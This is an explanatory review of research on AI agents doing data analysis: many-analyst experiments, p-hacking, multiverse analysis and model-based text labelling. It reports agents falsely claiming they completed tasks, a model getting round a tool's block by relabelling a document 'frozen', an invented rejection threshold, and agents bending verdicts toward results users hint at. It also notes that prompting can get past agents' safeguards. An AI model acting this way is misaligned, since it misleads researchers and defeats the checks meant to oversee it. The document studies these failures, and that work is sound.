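Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a year newer than the version of GPT-4o in the study, revised its position about twice as often. This seems to conflict with the researchers' claim that stronger models have more knowledge of chemistry but reason in much the same way. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the rates cannot be applied to current agents.

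A trace may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. The network that added 36 and 59 used mechanisms that an ordinary written explanation would not reveal. Science News cites research by Subbarao Kambhampati and others in which models wrote correct intermediate steps and then gave a wrong answer, or wrote incorrect steps and then gave a correct one. Models trained on nonsensical steps could still answer correctly. An agent may therefore use evidence without mentioning it, or write a textbook argument that did not influence its answer.

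### Whether a poor process undermines the result

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process behind the agents' results cannot justify those results until developers train models to reason well. Jablonka, one of the researchers, told Science News that scientists typically cannot trust a result unless they trust how it was obtained. The researchers take their standard from accounts of good inquiry, such as Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their own hypotheses.

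A reliabilist requires only that a process usually give true results. By this standard, the conclusion is too broad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed the molecule on the surface correctly in every scored trial, so a researcher has good reason to trust it with similar tasks even if its trace contains no attempt at refutation. The conclusion is right about identifying ions from a long list, but the 28% success rate is enough to show that the process is unreliable there, however scientific its reasoning looks.

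The graphs would add useful information if they helped researchers tell good results from bad ones. One could test this by comparing runs of the same agent on the same task to see whether those that use all their evidence succeed more often. If they do, a researcher who does not know the answer could use the trace to judge how far to trust the result. Comparing different kinds of task cannot test this, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much evidence they produce.

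How much the process matters also depends on what other checks are available. Mathematicians did not need to know how Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they could check the proof itself. A chemist can often test a proposed structure by comparing the sample with a known compound. But nobody can look up whether a small shift in membrane fats is a response to cold. Readers have to judge the argument for that interpretation, including which alternatives the agent considered and which results it left out. Kosmos did worst on this kind of interpretation, so evidence about the process would be most useful there.

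### When the data cannot answer the question

An analyst should notice when the data do not contain the answer, and this part of scientific reasoning is easier to test than a whole investigation. Kosmos failed to notice this in the study of cooled mice. It tried to rule out the possibility that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. That would require measuring how fast the molecules were forming, but the dataset contained only the amounts present at one moment.

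In *InfiniteScienceGym*, Bentham and Srikumar (2026) tested this ability with simulated research projects. Their program creates a project with folders, files and tables of data, then generates questions about it. Because the program generated the data, it can determine whether each question has an answer and what that answer is. A typical question asks for the median of one variable after selecting particular files and rows. The question has no answer if no rows meet the conditions, or if the variable consists of categories and so has no median.

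On 500 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 49.2% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 43.7%. Their most common problem was selecting the right files and rows. Both models did better at recognising unanswerable questions. Each found between 80% and 83% of them, and was right about as often when it said a question had no answer.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *TrustDABench*. They took ordinary questions about spreadsheets and damaged the data so that the questions could no longer be answered. They either removed a column, a file or the necessary values, or made the data contradict themselves, for example by giving two different columns the same heading. Suppose a hospital spreadsheet has two columns headed "weight", one recorded at admission and the other at discharge, with nothing to tell them apart. An analyst asked for the patients' average weight at admission should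 ask which column to use.

Ten experts helped confirm that the damaged questions were unanswerable. A model received one point if it declined to answer or asked for clarification for the right reason, and half a point if it mentioned the problem but answered anyway. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, with 24.21% of the possible points. It declined outright on only 13% of one set of questions and 20% of the other. Across all models, the score was 16.49% when data were missing and 0.46% when they conflicted.

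The two tests differ partly because the problem is easier to notice in *InfiniteScienceGym*, where a program that selects rows may return an empty table. When two columns have the same heading, code can often run without an error and return a plausible number. Shi and colleagues found that models tended to continue once their code ran. In about three quarters of the failures they examined, the model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning any problem.

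This is a failure of functional understanding, since a model can explain why contradictory records are a problem and still not look for them. Human analysts might also miss contradictions planted in a large spreadsheet, and Shi and colleagues did not report how often people do. For a researcher who wants a sound result, the error matters more than the comparison with people. Warnings in the prompt improved the models' scores, but they remained low. A short script that searches for repeated headings, or for several values of what should be a single fact, would catch many of these cases without any understanding.

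Shi and colleagues also altered tables in ways that left the correct answer unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5, the most stable model, got 9.1% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong after these changes. The most damaging change was adding rows explicitly labeled as non-observations, which every model sometimes included in its calculations. GPT-5.5 was best at declining to answer but ranked sixth of eight in this part of the test. A researcher who picks a model for one kind of reliability may therefore get less of another.

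### Guessing about facts

Models also differ in whether they admit they do not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The month before, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

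These rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, so 28% of its answers are wrong. At a rate of 4%, the second gives 16 wrong answers, less than 3% of its total. Both give the same number of correct answers, but the second is far more useful to someone who cannot check each one.

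The wide range shows that training a network to predict text does not inevitably make it guess often. A model that guesses less often does not necessarily understand more, because it can learn to decline without understanding the subject. It may also guess rarely on factual questions and still miss a contradiction in a spreadsheet, because it first has to look for one.

### Checks that the surrounding software can make

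A check of the process can establish whether an agent did the work it reports, without deciding whether it reasons like a scientist. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied such checks to five agent set-ups on 108 tasks. Every model had some successful runs in which no recorded calculation led to the answer, and every model sometimes falsely reported that it had completed a task. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of tasks got inconsistent scores over five runs. On a second set of tasks, only 42.2% of 180 recorded successes passed all the checks, and the rest failed mostly because they were unstable.

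A number may be correct even if its calculation wasn't recorded. But a researcher who plans to publish it needs to be able to reproduce it, and can check whether that's possible without settling what the model understands. Kosmos's links from statements to code help researchers make this kind of check.

Better software around the model, called a scaffold, might also prevent some errors. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt this, because the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But their own scores give reason for caution, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 at placing a molecule on a surface with the ReAct scaffold and 1.00 with the tool-calling scaffold. Averaging over models hides such differences, and the statistical analysis did not include a term for how well a scaffold suits a particular model. Both scaffolds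 were very simple, and neither required the agent to test a hypothesis before answering.

*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a commercial system that enforces rules of this kind. The software blocks an experiment until the agent has fixed its plan, so the agent cannot choose its criteria after seeing the result. The company reports no benchmark, so the effect on accuracy is unknown, but it does describe earlier failures. In one project, a tool would not mark a document as final, and the model got round this by saving the document again with the label "frozen". In another, the software required a numerical threshold for rejecting a historical claim, and the model invented one under which a gap of 20 years would refute the claim but a gap of 30 years would only weaken it. The software now requires a stated source for every threshold, but someone who knows the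 history still has to judge whether the source supports it.

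## Many AI analysts, one dataset

Even if software makes an agent commit to a plan before an experiment, someone still has to choose the plan. An analyst decides which variables to use, which cases to leave out and which statistical model to fit. Statisticians call a complete set of these choices a specification. Several specifications can be equally defensible and still give different answers from the same data, whether the analyst is a person or a language model.

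### Competent people disagree

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Allen and Peterson point out in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) that neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread.

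Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. All the teams had the same international survey data, but they could choose which countries and survey questions to include and whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by recent arrivals. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later reanalysis by George Borjas and Breznau found that the researchers' views on immigration were associated with the specifications they chose and the results they reported.

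A team's verdict, the conclusion it stated in words, did not simply follow from its estimates either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

These were trained researchers who understood regression and survey data, so comprehension does not guarantee agreement, and disagreement among models does not by itself show that they lack comprehension. This does not refute the sceptic's premise, which is that reliable analysis requires comprehension, not that comprehension is enough. But someone who reads a single analysis, by a person or a model, cannot tell how different another competent analyst's answer would have been.

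Studies of this kind are rare because they take so much work. One in finance, by Albert Menkveld and colleagues, took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years. Agents can do similar work in hours, and an experimenter can rerun them with different instructions.

### What agents disagree about

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, modelled an experiment on the finance study. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of these, 100 ran the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone on six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

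One hypothesis was about trading volume, which can mean either the dollar value of trades or the number of shares traded. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. The two groups had answered different questions, and neither had made a mistake. Share prices rose over the period, so the value of trading could grow while the number of shares traded fell.

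For two other hypotheses, a single choice explained 88% and 62% of the variance, but for the remaining three, no single choice explained more than 21%. Some of these choices look like technicalities. Many agents judged the market's efficiency by calculating autocorrelation, which shows whether a price movement tends to continue or to reverse. Agents that kept the sign of this number typically found a fall of 0.6% a year, while agents that dropped it found a rise of 1.6%. Dropping the sign treats continuation and reversal as equally inefficient, which is reasonable, but a reader would need to know the agent had done it.

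The choices also depended on the model. Most Sonnet agents (87%) used autocorrelation as their measure, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of teams in the human study worked with relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao note that their instruction sheet may have favoured a trend line. Whatever the cause, the spread of results from one family of models can understate how much competent analysts would disagree.

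Next, the agents received written reviews from other AI agents. After reading them, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of results hardly narrowed, because as many moved away from the middle of the group as towards it. Then each agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that ended up with the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%.

Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying rather than settling on the best method. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have gone in one direction. An analyst who understood why the two measures differ would have had little reason to swap one for the other, and could have reported both. A researcher who uses several agents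 to check one another should therefore keep each agent from seeing the others' reports, since agreement reached by copying is no evidence that the answer is right.

### Instructions to find support

Unlike in those experiments, Bertran and colleagues told the agents what to find. They ran four models 4,946 times across three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance lengthens programming tasks, and US election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate, so agents could not disagree merely by answering different questions, as the volume agents had.

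Each agent also received one of five attitudes. Three were neutrality, suspicion that the hypothesis was false, and confidence that it was true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it not to mention this instruction in its report. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited the full transcript of every run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or unsuitable methods. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

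When agents were given the stronger order to find support rather than the suspicious attitude, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher on the election surveys and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Most of this increase came from telling agents to look for support. Whether they doubted the hypothesis or were confident of it made only a modest difference.

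The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the stronger order and 23% under neutral instructions, which narrowed the gap in verdicts but did not close it. Among the neutral runs, it rejected 5% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been more likely to share the assumptions behind that model's work.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

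Alizadeh and colleagues looked separately at the estimates and the verdicts. They gave Breznau's immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times. Each time, it had to write a research plan before running any analysis, carry out the plan, and state whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Under neutral instructions, the agents' results resembled those of human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were too uncertain to distinguish from zero (59% for a random sample of 20 human teams, 61% for Codex and 77% for Claude Code). Codex fitted about as many models per run as the human teams, and Claude Code fitted about three times as many. The main exception was that both agents' estimates differed clearly from the human ones when the agents combined the survey questions into a single scale.

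The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fit the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. The paper quotes this wording but elsewhere describes the instruction as a request to audit an earlier null result. The table shows what changed.

| Agent | Instruction | Estimates significantly below zero | Runs with the verdict "support" |
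|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

With 20 runs in each group, the small changes in the estimates could be due to chance, but the change in Claude Code's verdicts, from 10% to 90%, is too large to be. Anyone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

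Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans said in advance what would count as support, for example at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Under the other instruction, only eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support. But 18 runs reached that verdict in total, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so too, compared with none of the 11 under neutral instructions. Missing rules therefore explain at most part of the change. The agent could also write a rule that was easier to satisfy, or read its results more generously, and the researchers found three runs in which it had loosened its standard.

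Claude Code did roughly what the user had asked, and Alizadeh and colleagues do not accuse it of deception. But a reader who sees the verdict without the instruction could be misled. Nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so the experiment does not show whether people would have resisted it better. As a simple precaution, a person could write the decision rule and use a short script to apply it to the table of estimates. The verdict would then have to follow from the estimates, although an agent could still choose which ones to include.

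### When a belief is enough

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a subtler prompt, telling the agent only that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Each agent's average estimate barely changed. Verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but chance could easily explain both increases.

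Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got the opposite result from the same surveys. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration outlook and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular finding. The agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points, so assigned beliefs reproduced about 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also differed on whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers and whether gut bacteria affect body weight.

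The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real relationship with attitudes. A gap of 0.8 points remained, and it could only have come from the agents' choices.

The designs of the experiments suggest why the results conflict.

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent sees results | After writing its plan | While it works | Over ten rounds of analysis |
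| When it hears about its belief | Once, at the start | Once, at the start | At the start, with a reminder every round |
| What the researchers compare | All estimates, and the verdict | The verdict and the main test | One model that the agent picks from 100 |
| Effect of belief alone | None detected | Modest | Large |

In each round, Miao and colleagues had the agent fit ten models, look at the results and decide what to try next. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the following rounds, and diverged further when each agent chose its final model. So in both immigration experiments, an agent's belief made little difference before it had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues then required their agents to follow the plan, whereas Miao and colleagues gave theirs nine more chances to react to results.

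According to the agents' notes, one with the anti-immigration outlook found a small negative association in a simple regression and treated it as a finding. Another, with the pro-immigration outlook, got essentially the same result, suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and added controls. Each response is sensible on its own, but doubting a result only when it is unwelcome is a bias, and people do this too.

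Other differences may also have contributed. Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, which should produce a wider gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt. Their prompt told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, while Alizadeh and colleagues told theirs not to tune results. The models differed too, although Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex. Freedom to choose what to measure is a less likely cause, because the gap persisted when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity in advance. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The next one could give Miao and colleagues' agents the same beliefs but make them commit to a plan first.

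Most of these reports would have passed review. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 31. The experts agreed only weakly, so a pass is not a strong endorsement. Like readers of a published paper, they saw only a summary of the chosen model and nothing about the other 99.

Samuel Asher and colleagues studied deliberate misuse in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. As Miao and colleagues summarise the study, a slanted request moved the agents' estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them. This fits Bertran and colleagues' findings. Prompting can evidently get past agents' safeguards against openly dishonest requests, and the ten-round experiment suggests that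 a long, interactive analysis can produce bias without any such request.

### Capable models may bend more

With real data, researchers can usually see that verdicts changed but not whether they became less accurate. Allen and Peterson therefore invented a dataset with a known answer. It contained the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and the effect of merging appeared late and only in some groups. They gave the dataset to 14 models, sometimes with neutral wording and sometimes with hints about the result somebody wanted.

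The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral wording were often the ones that shifted most in response to the hints. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst sees more ways to analyse the data, which gives it more ways to arrive at a desired result, and that it is better at working out what the user is hoping for. They had also considered the opposite possibility, that a capable model would recognise the hints as irrelevant and ignore them.

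If they are right, one kind of comprehension can make an analysis less reliable, because a model uses functional understanding to read a user's wishes correctly. The finding is also a reason not to choose a model only by its accuracy on neutral tests. But it comes from one simulated problem, and the pattern has exceptions. Codex hardly responded to the instruction that changed nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts.

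### Running all the defensible analyses

If several specifications are defensible, an analyst can run them all and report the spread of results. Statisticians proposed this method, called multiverse analysis, well before coding agents existed, but it was seldom practical because somebody had to list the choices and program every combination. Gao and Xiao start from a published paper with its data and code, and divide the work among agents so that none of them checks its own output.

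1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate. If it fails, the process stops.
2. Another agent lists the choices the researchers faced and the alternatives that the data allow. This produced between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A different agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also decides which significance test to use, before anyone has seen a result.
4. A further agent writes a program that runs the combinations of valid options for the most important choices, usually between 100 and 250 of them.
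5. A reviewing agent checks the program against the data and the list of options. Serious faults go back for repair.
6. The last agents compare the results with what the paper says about each choice, and write a report using only numbers that the program produced.

A person checks the set-up before the run begins. The review in step 5 found five faults serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major faults. For instance, one agent had built a test for spurious effects that was contaminated by the real effect, and the test's output would have looked plausible.

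Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous. They reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, two of which had two results each. They then counted how many alternative specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and how many gave one that was also statistically significant.

| Paper | Published direction | Published direction and significant |
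|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% |
| J | 93% | 47% |
| A | 100% | 30% |
| F, secondary result | 68% | 20% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| H | 77% | 0% |

The direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but the effect often lost its statistical significance. In Paper C this happened because of a single choice. The paper studied something that happened to whole areas but tested significance at a finer level. If a law changes in one state, a thousand shops in that state do not provide a thousand independent tests of the law. When the agents tested at the level of the areas, the *p*-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there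 were no effect.

The percentages don't measure how likely a finding is to be true. A low figure can mean that the dataset was too small to give a significant result under most methods. A high figure can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 specifications gave a significant result, but only an extra check revealed that 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

The percentages also depend on the judgements in steps 2 and 3. When a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the procedure, it agreed with the original rating on 221 of 334 matching options and reached the same overall conclusion on six of the ten papers. Most of the disagreements were about which significance test to use. For Paper H, none of the specifications were significant under one defensible test, and 38% were under another. For Paper I, the second model never proposed a control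 that the first had included in every specification, so it found 46% significant instead of 10%. A program can run the specifications without comprehension, but deciding which ones are valid takes knowledge of the subject, and experts may disagree about their validity too.

The procedure is therefore more useful as a list of choices to debate than as a score. The published papers did not mention many of the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten papers explicitly claimed a robustness that their own data did not support. An assessment cost between $28 and $96 and took about three hours of agent time, so authors could run one before submitting a paper. The ten papers were not a random sample, so they provide little evidence about how often published findings are fragile. The method also assumes the dataset is correct, so it would not catch texts that a model had mislabeled.

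Miao and colleagues use the spread differently, to measure how unusual one reported result is. They collected 4,392 specifications from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral outlooks, keeping only those that passed review. Their "*m*-value" for a reported result *t* is

*m* = 2 × min(share of specifications with results ≤ *t*, share with results ≥ *t*).

A result in the middle of the distribution has an *m*-value near 1, and one at the edge has an *m*-value near 0. If human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an *m*-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, which is consistent with selective reporting but would also arise if people used good methods that agents rarely use. In the experiment on market data, no agent used the approach that most human teams had chosen. A small *m*-value is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation,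 though there may be a good one.

### Replaying the agent

A different problem arises when an agent picks its analysis because the result looks good. An ordinary *p*-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data showed. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A sound test would give a false positive about 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had already influenced their choice of tests.

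Researchers can clear an AI agent's memory and see what it would have done with slightly different data, which they can't do with a person. Gunsilius and colleagues base their correction on this.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a result with a *p*-value, together with the code that produced it.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs that code on each. This is cheap, because the agent is not involved.
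3. She sorts the subsamples into those where the *p*-value is at least as small as the reported one and those where it is larger.
4. She resets the agent and gives it subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt. Each time, she records whether it chooses the same analysis again.

Let *a*₁ be the share of replays on the favourable subsamples in which the agent makes the same choice, and *a*₀ the share on the others. The corrected value is

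corrected *p* = *p* · *a*₁ / (*p* · *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *a*₀).

The formula applies Bayes' theorem. If there is no real effect, a valid *p*-value is as small as *p* in a share *p* of all possible datasets. The formula gives the share of datasets with a *p*-value that small among those on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. Suppose an agent reports *p* = 0.03 and repeats its choice in 80% of replays on favourable subsamples but 40% of replays on the others. The corrected value is (0.8 × 0.03) / (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.97), or about 0.058, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the agent chooses the same analysis equally often in both groups, the *p*-value stays at 0.03.

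In simulations, this brought the rate of false positives down to nearly 5%. The researchers also tried it on data from published studies. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statements about its own restraint are evidently a poor guide to whether it selected its result.

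The method treats the agent as a black box, so a researcher can use it without knowing how the model works or whether it understands anything. The agent's behaviour must be stable enough that its behaviour on subsamples reveals its behaviour on the full data. The data must also divide into independent units, which excludes most time series and maps. The prompt must stay fixed, and a researcher who looks at a result and asks the agent to try again adds a selection step that rerunning the agent cannot capture.

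A further assumption, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent", is that the agent implements its analysis correctly, describes it truthfully and can tell whether two descriptions refer to the same analysis. This is a lot to assume, because every model Sediqin and colleagues tested sometimes falsely reported finishing a task. A researcher can reduce the risk by reading the code from a sample of the replays.

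The correction also misses some biases. Suppose an agent with an anti-immigration outlook always measures immigration by the stock of foreign-born residents. Its choice does not depend on the results, so the replays don't change its *p*-value. But in the specifications that Miao and colleagues collected, stock measures tended to give negative estimates and flow measures tended to give positive ones. Somebody has to run the analysis both ways to discover that the answer depends on this choice.

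## Labelling texts for statistical studies

The agents in those experiments started from a finished table of data. In much of social science, researchers first have to make the table from texts. A political scientist may want to know whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. She has to decide whether each of thousands of sentences takes a right-wing economic position. She records each decision as 1 for right-wing and 0 otherwise, then uses a regression to test whether 1s are more common in the Conservative manifestos.

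Trained assistants used to do this reading with a codebook, which defines each category. When there was too much text for them, researchers counted words from a list or trained a small program on examples that people had labelled. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers judged such programs mainly by how well their labels agreed with people's. A language model can label texts without training examples, using definitions that the researcher puts into a prompt. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared language models that cost between about four cents and eight dollars per thousand texts at September 2026 prices.

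Researchers seldom care about any single label. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) points out that labels are almost always used in a further statistical analysis, so they are good enough if that analysis gives the right answer. Depending on the pattern of the errors, a few hundred wrong labels can make a study's conclusions wrong, or thousands can be harmless.

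### How often model labels change the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They first reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. The practice was recommended in 85 of them, and 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. They then took 37 labelling tasks with human labels from 21 published studies and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

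They generated 2,361 hypotheses by splitting each dataset in two, for example by the author's sex or by whether a tweet contained the word "Trump", and asking whether a label was more common in one part. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's labels, and compared the conclusions. They use the term "LLM hacking" for a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended it. They distinguish four types of error.

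| Error | With human labels | With model labels | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26.3% |
| Type II (missed effect) | Significant difference | No significant difference | 31.7% |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% |
| Type M (wrong magnitude) | Significant difference | Same direction, different size | Size off by 41% on average |

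Baumann and colleagues report wrong conclusions in about 31% of hypotheses for the best models and in about half for the smallest. These figures are averages of two error rates, not simple counts. For GPT-4o, the calculation is

(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 ≈ 31%,

which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. A researcher whose hypotheses were all true would have reached the wrong conclusion 36% of the time.

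Labels assigned at random had an overall risk of 53%, almost entirely because they missed 93% of the real differences. They produced false positives only 8% of the time. GPT-4o's labels produced false positives more than three times as often, even though they were far more accurate than random ones. Its errors must therefore often have been more common in one of the two groups than in the other.

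The test is strict in that it counts any *p*-value above 0.05 from the human labels as "no difference". If the human labels gave 0.06 and the model's labels gave 0.04, the test would count a false positive although the results are almost identical. The false-positive rate approached 70% close to the threshold, but errors were also common far from it, and the researchers' checks for uncertainty in the human results left the risk largely unchanged. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made labelling easier for the models.

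### What raises the risk

Baumann and colleagues looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion. Together, the features they measured explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher can't confidently predict which results will be wrong. Of that 15%, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference to find, 21% from the task, 10% from how far the result was from the significance threshold, and 8% from the accuracy of the labels. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing, depending on the model. Agreement among human annotators did not predict this risk.

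More accurate labels lowered the risk but did not remove it. On one task, the risk was still 50% with labels that had an accuracy score of 0.93 out of 1.

The wording of the prompt hardly mattered. Its level of detail and whether it included examples together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation. This figure slightly understates the value of a good prompt, because the analysis holds accuracy constant and a better prompt may raise accuracy. Still, careful wording alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

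Even when the average effect is small, a researcher who wants a particular answer can often get it by choosing which model and prompt to use. In the experiment, such choices could have produced a "significant" difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses without one, and could have made 68.3% of the real differences appear reversed. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a difference. Analysts have the same freedom when they choose a specification, but here the choice comes before the analysis begins.

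### What newer models do

This experiment used versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, all from 2025 or earlier. Studies of newer models cover parts of the same problem.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested the accuracy of 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and models from the GPT-5.6 family, on 18 tasks from a well-known 2023 benchmark. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of a category's texts that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct, and then averages over the categories. The best 2026 model for each task beat GPT-4's 2023 results on 16 of the 18. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained for the benchmark on labelled examples of each task separately, did better on nine of the 17 tasks where a comparison was possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score, 0.669 out of 1.

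Performance varies widely between tasks. The best model scored 0.925 at recognising types of figurative language, but none of the 19 scored above 0.314 at rating empathy in conversations between people offering each other support. Random guessing would have scored 0.333, and RoBERTa scored 0.716. RoBERTa may have learned from its training examples where the human annotators drew the line between weak and strong empathy, which a short instruction does not convey. Models can be nearly perfect on narrow tasks. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), GPT-5 was right 98.7% of the time when it sorted uses of the verb "consider" in historical American texts by whether they expressed an evaluation.

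A model's labelling accuracy doesn't determine whether a study's conclusion will be right. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, checked conclusions directly, using two questions with known answers. They tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. The first question was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer is presumably none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none when it read one review at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received ten at once. None of the five models released from mid-April 2026 onwards flagged more than 2% in any usable set-up.

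The second question was which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. Models should pick the later day about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted any result of 53% or more as a false effect and found 44. With 100 pairs of days, however, a result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two results reached that threshold, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro. So recent models seem to produce false effects less readily on these tasks. But neither task compares two groups of texts, and unequal errors between groups are the main danger in a regression.

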